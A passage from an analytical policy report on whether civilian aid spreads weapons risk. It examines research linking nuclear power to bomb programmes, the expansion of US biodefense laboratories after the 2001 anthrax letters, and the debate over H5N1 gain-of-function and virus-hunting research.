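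Miller also asked whether a nuclear power programme helps a country that has started work on a bomb to finish it. Of the nine countries that had both a weapons programme and a power programme, four succeeded (44%), compared with three of the eight that had only a weapons programme (37.5%). The rates are close, but they depend on how North Korea is classified. Miller places it in the second group because it never had a working power programme. Moving it to the first group would change the rates to 50% and about 29%.

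### Scrutiny, fuel supplies and sanctions

In Miller's view, a nuclear power programme makes a bomb technically easier to build but politically harder. A country with power reactors buys from foreign companies, has large sites that satellites can photograph, and usually accepts inspectors. It also has more to lose if its suppliers cut it off.

To test whether power programmes attract attention, he used 60 declassified American intelligence assessments of 15 countries that were pursuing weapons. Analysts underestimated the weapons programme in 14.8% of assessments where the country had a power programme, and in 51.5% where it did not. But they overestimated it in 48.1% of assessments where there was a power programme, against 15.2% where there was not. They were therefore right about 37% of the time with a power programme and 33% without one. Power programmes seem to have made American analysts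 more suspicious without making them much more accurate, though suspicion may be enough to help prevent proliferation.

The United States also had sanctions in place more often when a country pursued weapons alongside a power programme (29% of years) than when a country pursued them without one (8.9%).

Sweden shows how the dependence on suppliers works. In the late 1940s its government set up a nuclear energy programme partly to prepare for a weapons programme, since the reactors would produce plutonium as a by-product. The early reactors needed American heavy water, and using them to make weapons would have violated the spirit of Sweden's agreement with the United States. By 1963 Swedish officials had concluded that reactors using ordinary water and enriched uranium made more financial sense. Sweden would have to buy the uranium from the United States, which kept the price low to encourage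 countries to choose these reactors, and accept American inspections. The civilian programme thus became one of the reasons Sweden never built a bomb.

Taiwan was even more vulnerable. In 1977, most of the officials at a meeting about American demands thought Taiwan had to accept them, because it expected to get half its electricity from nuclear power and the United States controlled the fuel.

These restraints have failed when nobody enforced them. France, India, Pakistan and South Africa all acquired the bomb while they had nuclear power programmes. The United States never sanctioned France, and it waived its sanctions on India and Pakistan when other interests took priority. South Africa's leaders thought sanctions would continue because of apartheid, whatever they did about their weapons.

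Miller attributes the weak link between nuclear power and nuclear weapons largely to the efforts of people who worried about it. If he is right, his findings apply to reactors combined with decades of inspections, export rules and American pressure, and a supplier can't use them to predict what would happen without those conditions. India's CIRUS reactor, which Miller's data leave out, was supplied without international inspections and produced the plutonium for the country's 1974 nuclear test.

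The conditions may also be weakening. By 2017 only four of the 60 reactors under construction worldwide were American exports, so the United States had less nuclear trade it could threaten to cut off. Miller thought it could still apply pressure in other ways, such as restricting access to its financial system. In 2026 CNAS, a Washington think tank, warned that declining American influence and sharper competition between the great powers would give more countries a reason to seek nuclear weapons or the means to make them.

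### Scientists who can leave

The case for aid as a restraint could go further than Miller takes it. Hymans (2011), in *Proliferation Implications of Civil Nuclear Cooperation*, argues that aid can make a country less able to build a bomb because it changes the position of the scientists.

A weapons programme needs some of a country's best scientists and engineers to spend years on secret work that much of the world disapproves of. A physicist without foreign contacts may have little choice but to go along, while one who has trained abroad and knows foreign colleagues can take a job elsewhere or stay and object. Following the economist Albert Hirschman, Hymans calls leaving "exit", objecting "voice" and going along "loyalty". Aid makes exit and voice easier, so a government can no longer count on its scientists' loyalty.

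His case study is Yugoslavia under Tito, which received generous nuclear help from the United States, the Soviet Union and other European countries when there were few controls. He chose it as a hard test because a country with so much help and so little supervision should have become more capable. Instead, many of its scientists left or resisted the leadership, which hastened the collapse of the nuclear programme.

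A single country's case can show that aid sometimes hinders a government's nuclear ambitions, but not that it usually does. International contacts can also help a weapons programme, as A. Q. Khan's time in the Netherlands did. Hymans accepts that aid increased some countries' capacity, and objects mainly to the assumption that recipients get everything suppliers give.

He also reports statistical results by Philipp Bleek that support neither Fuhrmann nor Kroenig. In some of Bleek's models, countries with civilian nuclear aid were significantly less likely to acquire the bomb. Bleek did not believe aid could have this effect and suspected that an unmeasured factor was responsible. The departure of scientists is one possible explanation. But if an unmeasured factor could produce Bleek's negative result, another could equally produce Fuhrmann's positive one.

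### Few cases, and causes that may run backwards

All of this research is based on very few events. CNAS notes that only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, although many more have explored or pursued them. The estimates depend on a handful of countries, even when the data include thousands of country-years in which nothing happened.

Only one country in Miller's comparison of working reactors started a weapons programme. If reactors made no difference, the background rate of 0.25% would predict about one and a half such countries, so one more would have moved the observed rate from slightly below the background rate to slightly above it. One event in 592 country-years is statistically compatible with a true annual rate between almost zero and about 0.9%, so this comparison can't rule out that working reactors triple the risk. Miller acknowledges that his tests have limited power,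 but replies that if reactors had a strong effect, he would expect large but uncertain positive estimates, whereas most of his were small and negative.

Reverse causation is a separate problem, and more data wouldn't remove it. A government that already wants a bomb has a reason to ask for civilian help, so the wish for a bomb may cause the aid. France, North Korea, South Africa, South Korea and Taiwan all began building power reactors only after they had started weapons programmes. A researcher who ignored the order of events could count all five as evidence that reactors lead to bombs.

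To guard against this, Miller matched reactors in one year with weapons programmes that began in the next. This gets the order of events right, but a government may want a bomb for years before it takes a step that researchers would notice. Sweden's government did, and its energy programme was part of the preparation for a bomb.

Suppliers' choices about whom to help also make the effect of aid harder to measure. In a separate study of the same 2,000 agreements, Fuhrmann found that countries give civilian nuclear help to their allies, to the enemies of their enemies and, if they are democracies, to other democracies. The enemy of an enemy has at least one dangerous rival, and so a reason to want a bomb whether or not it gets help, which would make aid look more dangerous than it is. An ally of a nuclear power has less need of its own bomb, which would make aid look safer than it is. Kroenig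 and Miller both controlled for rivalries and alliances, but researchers can do this only roughly. Assigning reactors at random would avoid the problem but, as Miller notes, nobody can do that.

### Which findings fit together

Kroenig and Miller can both be right. Help with enrichment or reprocessing may make it much easier to finish a bomb, while power reactors under inspection don't lead many governments to start one.

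Miller also thinks his results are compatible with those of Fuhrmann and of Brown and Kaplow, because the political restraints are weaker for small amounts of help. A country loses little if an IAEA project or a cooperation agreement ends, but it may face a serious economic problem if it loses the fuel for its power stations. On this account, small projects are riskier than their size suggests, because they pass on useful skills without giving anyone much leverage over the recipient.

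Fuhrmann and Miller classified some of the same countries differently, which may explain part of the apparent contradiction between their findings on nuclear power. More than twenty countries in Fuhrmann's data signed an agreement related to nuclear power but had not begun building a power reactor by 2003. Five of them, Australia, Egypt, Iraq, Libya and Syria, also pursued nuclear weapons at some time. Fuhrmann's data include their power agreements, while Miller's record them as countries without power programmes. If these five signed before they began pursuing weapons, they strengthen the link Fuhrmann found and weaken the one Miller was looking for.

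Bleek's results are harder to reconcile with the others, and they make Fuhrmann's broadest claim, that even training and research reactors spread the bomb, the least secure of the main findings. The claim is plausible, and India is a good example, but the evidence for an average effect across all recipients is mixed. The evidence that enrichment and reprocessing aid spread the bomb is stronger, because the mechanism is direct and the estimated effect is large even among countries that already had weapons programmes.

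These studies all address the causation test, but none estimates how much harm the extra weapons programmes caused or weighs it against the electricity, medicine and inspections that came with the aid. They therefore can't show whether the aid did more harm than good overall.

India, Pakistan and South Africa all used their power programmes to justify the fuel plants that later made their bomb material, so their histories bear on what suppliers should sell. Miller advises the United States to stop demanding the "gold standard" ban on enrichment and reprocessing, because buyers can go to Russia instead and Washington would lose its influence over them. His regressions don't test this advice, since they count power reactors rather than fuel plants.

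Congress is likely to face this choice repeatedly. Several American cooperation agreements are before it or on their way, according to the Center for the National Interest's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation in an Era of Strategic Competition*. In the Saudi case, Miller's evidence is somewhat reassuring about the reactors, provided that the United States would cut off supplies if Saudi Arabia sought a bomb. It is much less reassuring about an enrichment plant, the kind of help Kroenig found most closely tied to getting a bomb.

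## American biodefense laboratories after the anthrax letters of 2001

After the anthrax letters killed five people in 2001, the United States paid for many more laboratories to study dangerous germs. The FBI later concluded that a scientist at an existing biodefense laboratory had sent the letters. If so, biodefense funding had supplied the germ, equipment and skill used in the attack, and the new laboratories increased the supply of all three.

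### The case against Bruce Ivins

Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist, had worked for 28 years at the Army's biodefense laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland, where he helped develop an anthrax vaccine for American troops and grew spores for experiments. In August 2008, about a week after he died of a drug overdose, the FBI named him as the only culprit. It closed the case in February 2010 with the same conclusion, but no court ever tested the evidence.

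GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2009) lists the FBI's main points about Ivins. He kept a flask of spores with the same mutations as the spores in the letters. He had worked late at night around the dates of both mailings and could not adequately explain this to investigators. In the months before the attacks, he had told a colleague that he feared losing control of his behaviour. He was also under pressure to help a company regain approval for an anthrax vaccine that he considered essential.

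A National Academies committee reviewed the science at the FBI's request. It reported in February 2011 that the genetic evidence was consistent with the flask being the source of the spores but did not prove it, partly because the same mutations could have arisen in another culture. It concluded that the science alone could not establish where the spores came from. The committee took no view on Ivins's guilt, and the FBI's case also rested on his behaviour. However, Scientific American's *Postal Anthrax Aftermath* reports that some 100 scientists had access to the strain he managed, so someone else could have taken the spores. An American biodefense scientist therefore probably sent the letters, but this is unproven.

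### Counting the money and the laboratories

Civilian biodefense funding rose almost eightfold, from $690 million in the 2001 fiscal year to $5.4 billion in 2008, according to an estimate quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of High-Containment Biological Laboratories*. Much of the money went to things other than research, such as stockpiles of medicine. GAO put the new research funding at $1 billion a year.

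Counting the laboratories is harder than adding up the funding. American guidelines define four biosafety levels. Level 3 (BSL-3) is for germs such as anthrax that can cause lethal disease when inhaled. Level 4 (BSL-4) is for germs such as Ebola, and staff work in air-supplied suits or with sealed cabinets. Published totals for BSL-4 laboratories look contradictory because they include different things.

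| Date | BSL-4 total | What the total includes |
|---|---|---|
| Before the 2001 attacks | 5 | Existing laboratories |
| 2007 | 15 | Existing laboratories and new ones at various stages, at least one of them only planned |
| June 2009 | 7 | Working laboratories |
| 2011 | 8 | Working laboratories, at six organisations |
| End of 2024 | 8 | Organisations approved for BSL-4 work, some of which may have several laboratories |

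The tripling by 2007 thus came mostly from planned laboratories. Through 2008 only five organisations had a working BSL-4 laboratory. The 2011 figure comes from the National Research Council's *United States High-Containment Biological Labs and Regulations* (2012), which also left out laboratories built to BSL-4 standards but operating at a lower level.

Nobody knows the total number of BSL-3 laboratories. The best figures come from the federal select agent programme, which registers organisations that hold certain especially dangerous germs and toxins. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) runs it jointly with the Department of Agriculture. GAO reported the following growth on the CDC side of the programme.

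| | 2004 | 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations with BSL-3 laboratories | 150 | 242 |
| BSL-3 laboratories | 415 | 1,362 |
| People with permission to handle listed agents | 8,335 | 10,365 |
| Inspectors | 25 | 28 |
| Annual budget | $14.2 million | $12.1 million |

By 2010 the number of registered laboratories had reached 1,495. The National Research Council points out that this count is only a rough guide to BSL-3 capacity. Some listed agents don't need BSL-3 conditions, some germs that do need them aren't on the list, and a few of the registered laboratories are abroad.

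The number of laboratories more than tripled between 2004 and 2008, while the number of people with access rose by only 24%. Part of the difference may come from how laboratories were counted, since an organisation could report a suite of rooms as one laboratory or several. Full registration began only in November 2003, so some of the early growth may also have been existing laboratories registering. But there was also a building boom, in which state public health departments went from 69 BSL-3 laboratories in 2001 to 139 in 2003.

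The register has since shrunk by about 40%, in both organisations and people. In February 2009 it covered 386 organisations and about 15,300 people across both agencies. At the end of 2024 it covered 230 organisations, 181 of them approved for BSL-3 work, and 8,902 people, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's latest annual report. This does not show that high-containment work as a whole has declined, because laboratories that study unlisted germs need not register. The ordinary virus that causes Covid-19, for example, is not on the list.

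### Many builders and no national plan

No single agency planned the expansion. Each considered its own mission and budget. The Department of Defense began a $683 million enlargement of the Fort Detrick laboratory where Ivins had worked. The Department of Homeland Security planned one centre to trace the origin of germs used in attacks and another to study animal diseases. The National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), the main funder of civilian research, helped pay for two BSL-4 laboratories and 13 regional BSL-3 laboratories at universities.

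The Congressional Research Service explained that universities built high-containment laboratories partly to compete for federal grants and recruit staff. The Service also warned that new laboratories could lead to more spending, because an agency with an expensive building has a reason to request a larger research budget to justify it.

By April 2004 the National Institutes of Health, NIAID's parent agency, had announced plans for 20 times as much BSL-4 space as it already had. NIAID's deputy director admitted to Scientific American that without a needs assessment he could not say whether the country required six times more space or 100 times more.

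In 2009 GAO recommended that the White House choose one body to determine how many laboratories the country needed and their combined risk. The National Security Staff replied that this would not be a good use of resources. GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2013) found that the country still had no national assessment and no national standards for designing or running the laboratories. At CDC's new BSL-4 building in Atlanta, construction workers on a neighbouring site had cut a grounding cable and compromised the electrical system. Nobody noticed the damage until CDC investigated a power failure. Local building codes had not required anyone to check the cable.

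The White House science office accepted the recommendations in 2013 but denied that the number of laboratories had grown or that the overall risk had increased. GAO cited the registration figures as evidence that the number had grown. It also argued that more laboratories must mean more total risk, because every laboratory has some chance of an accident.

That argument assumes that individual laboratories did not become safer. But with 3.3 times as many laboratories, the average risk at each would have had to fall by about 70% to keep the total risk from rising.

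Nobody measured whether safety improved nearly that much. In 2007 GAO told Congress that laboratories with less experience would be riskier, but in 2009 it wrote that nobody knew how new and established laboratories compared. Inspectors' workload also grew, from about 17 registered BSL-3 laboratories per CDC inspector in 2004 to 49 in 2008.

### Accidents at Texas A&M, CDC and Dugway

In February 2006 a researcher at Texas A&M University caught brucellosis while cleaning a test chamber, after helping with an experiment that turned *Brucella* bacteria into an airborne mist. She was experienced with tuberculosis but had no training in the hazards of *Brucella* and no authorisation to work with it. Federal inspectors visited the campus 13 days later and noticed nothing. Her doctor first diagnosed flu, and she was seriously ill by the time a state laboratory identified the infection, about nine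 weeks after the experiment.

The university did not report the case for a year, until a watchdog group found it in documents obtained for another purpose. Blood tests also suggested that three other workers had been exposed to the bacterium that causes Q fever. CDC suspended the university's work with listed agents in 2007, and the university later paid a $1 million fine.

CDC had serious lapses of its own in 2014. In June, one of its Atlanta laboratories sent anthrax samples to colleagues in less secure rooms without making sure the bacteria were dead. CDC first estimated that up to 75 staff might have been at risk and offered them antibiotics, and none fell ill. In July, it disclosed that its influenza laboratory had accidentally contaminated a sample of a much milder flu strain with the dangerous H5N1 bird flu virus, then shipped the sample to the Department of Agriculture. Scientists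 there became suspicious when their chickens died, but no person caught the virus.

CDC announced on 11 July that it had stopped shipping high-hazard biological material. Five days later, GAO said oversight of high-containment laboratories was still fragmented and relied on self-policing, according to Safety+Health's *High-containment labs need oversight, GAO says*.

In May 2015 a company in Maryland found live anthrax in a sample that the Army's Dugway Proving Ground in Utah had shipped as dead. Dugway killed its spores with radiation, but its tests for surviving spores were not sensitive enough to catch every failure. It had been shipping such samples for more than a decade, largely for developing anthrax detectors and other defences. A Pentagon review that July counted 86 recipient laboratories in the United States and seven other countries, and later tracing raised the total to nearly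 200. Nobody fell ill this time either.

These accidents did little harm, partly because of luck and partly because anthrax and brucellosis rarely spread from person to person. The same mistakes with a contagious virus could have done much more, especially if scientists had deliberately made it more transmissible.

### How often laboratory workers are infected

Counts of reported accidents are a poor measure of how dangerous the laboratories are. The Associated Press found more than 100 accidents and missing shipments between 2003 and 2007, and the number rose as more laboratories did the work (Insurance Journal, 2007). But "missing" often meant that the paperwork was wrong. CDC's *Thefts, Losses, or Releases of Select Agents or Toxins* covers 74 reports from February 2003 to the end of 2006, of which 28 concerned possible losses. In ten of those 28, an organisation could not account for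 some vials, and investigators blamed poor record-keeping.

In 2024 alone the programme received 273 reports of releases, a term that includes needlesticks, animal bites and spills outside a safety cabinet. Registered organisations sent only 83 of these reports. The other 190 came from unregistered organisations, including hospital laboratories that test a patient's sample without knowing what is in it, so the total does not show a huge increase in releases at registered ones.

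Infections are a better measure than reports. In *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity specialist Thomas Inglesby (2014) estimated an infection rate of 0.2% per laboratory per year. They based it on four infections in fewer than 2,044 laboratory-years. With so few infections, the true rate could easily be half or double that.

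It is also unclear what the estimate counts as a laboratory. Its data cover 2004 to 2010, but GAO's annual totals of BSL-3 laboratories add up to 4,821 for 2004 to 2008 alone. The 2,044 must therefore count organisations, which had between five and six registered laboratories each in 2008. The choice of unit changes any estimate of the national total, because a rate of 0.2% gives about three infections a year for 1,495 laboratories but about one every 20 months for 300 organisations.

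Recent figures are consistent with the lower total. The Federal Select Agent Program recorded one sick worker in 2023 and none in 2024, which is one illness in about 456 organisation-years, or 0.2% again. However, a single case can't confirm a rate, and the worker may have been at an unregistered laboratory.

All these estimates miss infections that nobody recognises or reports. The Texas A&M case came to light by accident, and the experts GAO consulted thought it highly probable that many incidents go unreported. The estimates also cover only infections of workers. The risk of an outbreak depends as well on the chance that a sick worker infects other people, which is close to zero for anthrax and considerable for a virus like influenza.

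According to the Federal Select Agent Program, work with listed agents in regulated laboratories has killed no laboratory workers since 2003 and caused no reported illness among the general public. This record is reassuring, but it excludes deaths from agents the program does not regulate. In 2009 a scientist in Chicago died after an infection with a weakened plague strain that was exempt from the rules, and in 2012 a researcher in San Francisco died from meningitis bacteria that are not on the list.

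The programme also reports no outbreaks among animals. But in 2014 a listed bacterium under study at Tulane University's primate centre in Louisiana infected monkeys that were not part of the research. The infections stayed within the centre, which may be why the programme does not count them as an outbreak. The centre also houses one of NIAID's 13 regional laboratories.

### The danger from insiders

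Better safety equipment does not stop a scientist who wants to cause harm. Richard Ebright, a microbiologist at Rutgers University, told Scientific American in 2008 that the government had multiplied this danger. He said the number of institutions and people with access to live, virulent bioweapons agents had grown 20- to 30-fold, to about 400 institutions and 15,000 people, and that each was a potential source of another attack.

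Ebright's totals match the register, but his growth rate is doubtful. It implies that no more than about 20 institutions had such access before 2001. Yet when Congress made registration compulsory in 2002, about 200 organisations destroyed their stocks or gave them away to avoid registering. Many may have held only toxins or a few old samples, but dangerous material was clearly more widespread before the expansion than his comparison suggests. The count of 15,000 people also includes maintenance, security and computer staff.

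GAO observed that Ivins, if guilty, was one attacker in about 60 years among several thousand people with the opportunity. If the risk had grown 20-fold along with access, there would be an attack about once every three years, or roughly five between 2008 and 2024, but no attack is known from that period. This counts against the most alarming version of the argument, though it does not show that insiders are harmless, because a rate based on one event is very uncertain.

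Screening probably deserves only a little of the credit. Ivins passed a polygraph test about the attacks, analysed the letters for investigators and in 2003 received the Defense Department's highest civilian award. When the Army barred him from its high-containment rooms in November 2007, he was still certified under its programme for vetting staff reliability.

Everyone on the register must pass an FBI check, which is an electronic search of official records. In 2024 it excluded 18 people, mostly because of their immigration status or a criminal conviction. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity found little evidence that more intrusive vetting can identify dangerous insiders.

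Inventories can't solve the problem either, because germs multiply. Nobody can know exactly how many bacteria a flask contains, and a thief needs only a few to grow more.

### What the spending produced

In October 2002 NIAID's director, Anthony Fauci, promised a vaccine and a treatment for each of about two dozen bioweapon diseases within ten years. Many experts thought this unrealistic, and six years later Scientific American reported that no company had commercially manufactured any of the promised products. Most of the diseases still had no new vaccine when the ten years ended.

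But the article appeared too early to judge the programme. Michael Kurilla, a senior NIAID official, pointed at the time to a safer smallpox vaccine from the Danish company Bavarian Nordic, which he thought might also help against other infections. American regulators approved it in 2019 for smallpox and for mpox, a related disease. When mpox spread in 2022, the country already had a vaccine, and health workers gave more than a million doses. American studies found that two doses cut the risk of mpox by about two-thirds or more.

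Regulators also approved new antibody treatments for anthrax in 2012 and 2016 and a smallpox drug in 2018. NIAID scientists developed an antibody treatment for Ebola. In a trial in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, about 35% of the patients who received it died, compared with about 50% of those who received an older antibody treatment. The anthrax drugs would be useful mainly in another attack, so their value depends on how likely an attack is.

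The money also improved diagnosis. In 1998, 12 of the 38 states that answered a survey had a public health laboratory at BSL-3, and by 2009 all 50 states did. These laboratories belong to a national network that can test for dangerous germs in an emergency. They are also useful in ordinary years, because brucellosis, botulism and other diseases on the list occur naturally. In 2024 CDC received 817 reports of listed agents in samples from people.

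It is unclear how many of these benefits required so many new laboratories. The clearest example is smallpox research, because an international agreement confines work with the live virus to one American and one Russian site, and the American site, CDC in Atlanta, already had BSL-4 laboratories before 2001. Ebola research did need BSL-4 laboratories, but several already existed. The spending could therefore have been worthwhile even if the country built more laboratories than it needed.

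The stricter rules are another benefit. Before 2001 federal law regulated the transfer of listed agents between laboratories but not their possession. Congress then required registration, background checks and security plans. After 2010 the government tightened the requirements for the most dangerous agents and shortened the validity of security clearances from five years to three.

Compliance was poor at first. Government inspectors found that 11 of the 15 universities they examined were not following all the rules. By June 2011 sixteen organisations had paid modest penalties totalling $2.1 million. In 2017 GAO criticised the programme's lack of independent oversight, The Scientist reported. CDC, for example, helps run the programme and also has its own laboratories.

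Apart from its rules for listed agents, the United States still has no general federal law on laboratory safety with enforceable penalties, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity*. Privately funded research is mostly outside federal policy. In Britain, a new high-containment laboratory must notify a national regulator and get its consent or a licence before starting work.

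### How secret defensive work looks from abroad

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans developing germ weapons but allows work for protective purposes, and outsiders can't easily tell the two apart.

American officials had given rivals cause for suspicion even before the letters. In September 2001 the New York Times revealed that the CIA had built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb, and that the Pentagon planned to recreate a strain of anthrax that might defeat vaccines. Officials described both projects as defensive. After the attacks the Department of Homeland Security set up its new centre at Fort Detrick, where much of the work is secret. In 2004 three arms-control specialists warned that some of the centre's planned research could look like weapons development and might even violate the convention. One of them, James Leonard, had led the American delegation that negotiated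 it.

Their concern has a precedent. The Soviet Union secretly expanded its germ weapons programme after signing the convention. Some of its scientists later said they had believed the Americans were doing the same, although President Nixon had ended the American offensive programme in 1969. Soviet leaders may simply have found the belief convenient, but the case shows how a government can justify a weapons programme by pointing to a rival's laboratories.

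There is no public evidence that the American expansion after 2001 led any country to start or enlarge a weapons programme, though the charge is plausible and would matter a great deal if true. High-containment laboratories also spread around the world for other reasons, including concern about new diseases. Russia has made many accusations about American-funded laboratories in neighbouring countries, but these are weak evidence that it really fears them.

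### Purpose, causation and net effect

The programme passes the purpose test more clearly than Atoms for Peace did. Congress and the administration wanted treatments and better tests for germs that had just killed people. Some universities mainly wanted grants, but they were recipients rather than funders.

This case also passes the causation test for the number of laboratories, though the funding did not cause all of the growth. Three of the BSL-4 laboratories date from the 1990s, and outbreaks such as SARS in 2003 would have led to some building anyway. But GAO judged biodefense research to be the main cause of the increase, and it is hard to see who else would have paid for 13 regional laboratories at once. The argument for causation is weaker for the number of people and places with dangerous stocks, because the rules that came with the money led many organisations to leave the field.

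Nobody has shown that total expected harm rose. The known accidents since 2001 made a small number of workers ill, while the mpox vaccine and the Ebola treatment have helped many more people. On that record the programme has probably done more good than harm so far.

The record is too short to settle the question, because most of the expected harm comes from rare disasters. If laboratories caused an outbreak among the public once every ten years on average, there would be about an 11% chance of seeing none in 22 years. An outbreak would probably be limited if the germ did not spread between people, but a single escape of a contagious germ could outweigh all the benefits.

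A smaller expansion under the same rules would probably have produced most of the benefits with less danger. The government could not tell how much smaller, because it never worked out how many laboratories it needed.

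## Research on dangerous viruses meant to prevent pandemics

Most of the laboratories built after the anthrax letters handled germs that already existed. Some research meant to prevent pandemics creates a new danger, either by giving a virus an ability it lacked or by finding out which wild viruses could cause a pandemic. The United States has funded both kinds of research. It has written and revised rules for such research for more than a decade, and in July 2026 it banned federal funding for much of this work.

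A "gain of function" is a genetic change that gives an organism a new or stronger trait. These changes often happen in nature, and most research on them is uncontroversial. The dispute is about the small share of experiments that could make a germ more dangerous to people, which GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026) calls "gain-of-function research of concern".

### The H5N1 influenza studies

In 1997, people in Hong Kong caught H5N1 bird flu directly from poultry. By 2011, the virus had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it hardly ever passed from one person to another. Some virologists thought it would never spread easily among people, since it had circulated in poultry for years without adapting to them. Others feared that a few mutations would allow it to. Which view was right affected how much governments should spend on preparing for an H5N1 pandemic.

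NIH funded two teams to study whether H5N1 could become able to spread through the air between mammals. Ron Fouchier led one at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Each team produced a form of the virus that spread through the air between ferrets, whose airways resemble human ones. H5N1 can therefore gain this ability in at least one mammal, but nobody knows whether either team's virus would spread among people.

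Fouchier announced his result at a conference in September 2011. In December the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, asked the journals Nature and Science to publish the teams' conclusions without the details needed to repeat the work. The board had never made such a request before. Its members feared that a terrorist might copy the viruses, or that a careless laboratory might do so and let them escape. In January 2012 leading flu researchers agreed to stop such experiments for 60 days, but the moratorium lasted a year.

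The board changed its mind in March 2012, after both teams had revised their papers. It voted unanimously to let Kawaoka publish in full, and by 12 to 6 to let Fouchier do the same. Fouchier had made clear that ferrets did not die when they caught his virus through the air. The board also heard new evidence that the results could help surveillance, and officials had found no practical way to share the details only with scientists who needed them. Nature published Kawaoka's paper in May and Science published Fouchier's in June.

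By then it was late to contain the knowledge, because the experiments were finished and many people had seen the papers. NIH could have prevented the problem more easily before the work began. Two teams got similar results at about the same time, but NIH had paid for both, so this is weak evidence that somebody would have done the work without NIH funding.

The government responded with new conditions for funding research on H5N1 and 14 other agents, according to Malakoff and Enserink's *New U.S. Rules Increase Oversight of H5N1 Studies, Other Risky Science* (2013).

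### Hunting for viruses in wild animals

Between 2009 and 2020 USAID, the American foreign aid agency, spent about $200 million on PREDICT, a programme to find dangerous viruses in wildlife before they infected people. Its teams sampled bats, rodents, primates and people living near them in some 30 countries. They found more than 900 new viruses, including many coronaviruses and, in bats in Sierra Leone, a relative of Ebola. PREDICT also trained local scientists and equipped laboratories, which was useful whatever the teams found. But it did not find the virus that causes Covid-19 before the pandemic began.

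USAID announced a successor, DEEP VZN, in October 2021. Washington State University was to lead the five-year, $125 million project, which would collect more than 800,000 samples, mostly from wildlife (Lewiston Tribune, 2023). Critics feared that field staff might catch a virus from an animal, or laboratory staff from a sample, and start the kind of pandemic the project was meant to prevent.

Two White House biosecurity officials, Jason Matheny and Daniel Gastfriend, shared these concerns. According to BMJ Group, they privately advised USAID's head, Samantha Power, in December 2021 to shut the programme down. She ordered a review instead. In July 2023 USAID told Senate aides that it was ending DEEP VZN, and it confirmed this publicly in September, citing "the relative risks and impact of our programming". The programme had found no viruses. Fronteras Desk's *USAID virus monitoring program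 gets canceled* reports that DEEP VZN had received about 10% of its money and had not yet been approved for field work.

Finding pandemic-capable viruses might have been more dangerous than failing to find them. In *Pandemic virus prediction and the proliferation of accessible weapons of mass destruction* (2021), Kevin Esvelt, a biotechnologist at MIT, warned Congress that a public list of such viruses would be a list of weapons. He estimated that nature contains millions of viruses, of which perhaps a few hundred could cause a pandemic, so an attacker would not know which to choose. Laboratory tests that identified one would supply the missing knowledge, and inspectors can't control a published result the way they can monitor a reactor. Esvelt compared these tests to nuclear tests, because both show that a weapon would work.

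Esvelt estimated that more than 5,000 people with doctorates could make most known viruses. He started from two million graduates in relevant fields, then guessed that one in 20 had some of the right training and that one in 20 of those had enough skill. If both fractions were one in 100 instead, the total would be 200, which is still far more than the number of nuclear-armed states. But the danger also depends on how many of these people would want to cause a pandemic, and there is much less evidence about that.

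Esvelt also doubted the benefits of identifying pandemic viruses in advance. Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine in less than two days, so knowing the virus earlier would have saved little time unless companies had also tested vaccines on people before the outbreak. Supporters of virus hunting, such as the EcoHealth Alliance, a New York charity, expected it to speed up vaccines and to show where people should avoid contact with animals. Esvelt thought governments could keep most of the benefit by watching for early infections in places where people and animals meet. He wanted to end only the laboratory tests of whether a virus could cause a pandemic, which he estimated made up considerably less than 1% of virology.

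By his account, scientists had spent well over $100 million on the search without finding a truly credible threat. This weakens the case for the programme's benefits, but it also means PREDICT had not yet produced the list he feared.

### Why estimates of the accident risk differ so much

Critics of the H5N1 experiments worried about accidents as well as misuse. In 2014 Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby estimated how many deaths to expect from a year of such work. They multiplied the chance that a worker would be infected, the chance that this infection would start a pandemic, and the number of people the pandemic would kill.

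For the first of these, they used either their rate of 0.2% per laboratory per year or a rate of about 1% per full-time worker, which was based on a handful of infections in NIAID's own laboratories. They based their range for the chance of a pandemic on simulations of flu outbreaks. The table uses the per-worker rate, and its figures for pandemic deaths are derived from their published totals.

| | Infection per worker per year | Chance that one infection starts a pandemic | Deaths in the pandemic | Expected deaths per worker per year |
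|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low estimate | 1% | 5% | 20 million | 10,000 |
| High estimate | 1% | 60% | 1.7 billion | 10 million |

The high estimate is 1,000 times the low one because it assumes a chance of a pandemic 12 times as high and a death toll about 85 times as large. It is close to a worst case. For 1.7 billion people to die, the virus would have to infect about 40% of humanity and kill 60% of those infected. Roughly 60% of people with confirmed H5N1 infections have died, but the true death rate is probably lower because doctors miss mild cases. The virus might also become less deadly as it adapted to people.

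Fouchier replied in 2015 that average accident rates did not apply to his laboratory. His staff used sealed cabinets and had been vaccinated against H5N1, and after an accident they would receive antiviral drugs and go into quarantine. Taking these precautions into account, he estimated one pandemic every 33 billion years. Lipsitch and Inglesby's figures imply one every 800 to 10,000 years for a single laboratory, so Fouchier's interval is more than three million times longer than even the top of their range.

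Both sides are estimating how often a pandemic would start, not how many people it would kill. Their estimates differ because they disagree about how much precautions reduce the risk. Suppose four precautions each stop 99% of the infections that get past the others. If they fail independently, together they cut the risk by a factor of 100 million. But if one accident in 1,000 defeats all four at once, the risk can't fall by more than a factor of 1,000.

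Drugs and quarantine do not help workers who don't know they have been exposed. The scientists who received CDC's contaminated flu sample in 2014, for example, did not know that it contained H5N1. Fouchier's laboratory was probably safer than average, but nobody could have enough evidence to support a figure of 33 billion years, which is more than twice the age of the universe.

These risks have to be weighed against the deaths the research could prevent. Esvelt lists five pandemics since 1889 that each killed more than a million people. On common estimates, they killed roughly 70 million people, or about half a million a year. At the bottom of Lipsitch and Inglesby's range, one laboratory would cause an expected 2,000 deaths a year, so its research would need to cut pandemic deaths by 0.4% to offset them. Near the top, expected deaths exceed a million a year, and the laboratory would do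 more harm than good even if it prevented every natural pandemic. Fouchier's estimate of the risk is so low that almost any benefit would justify the work.

### Benefits for surveillance and vaccines

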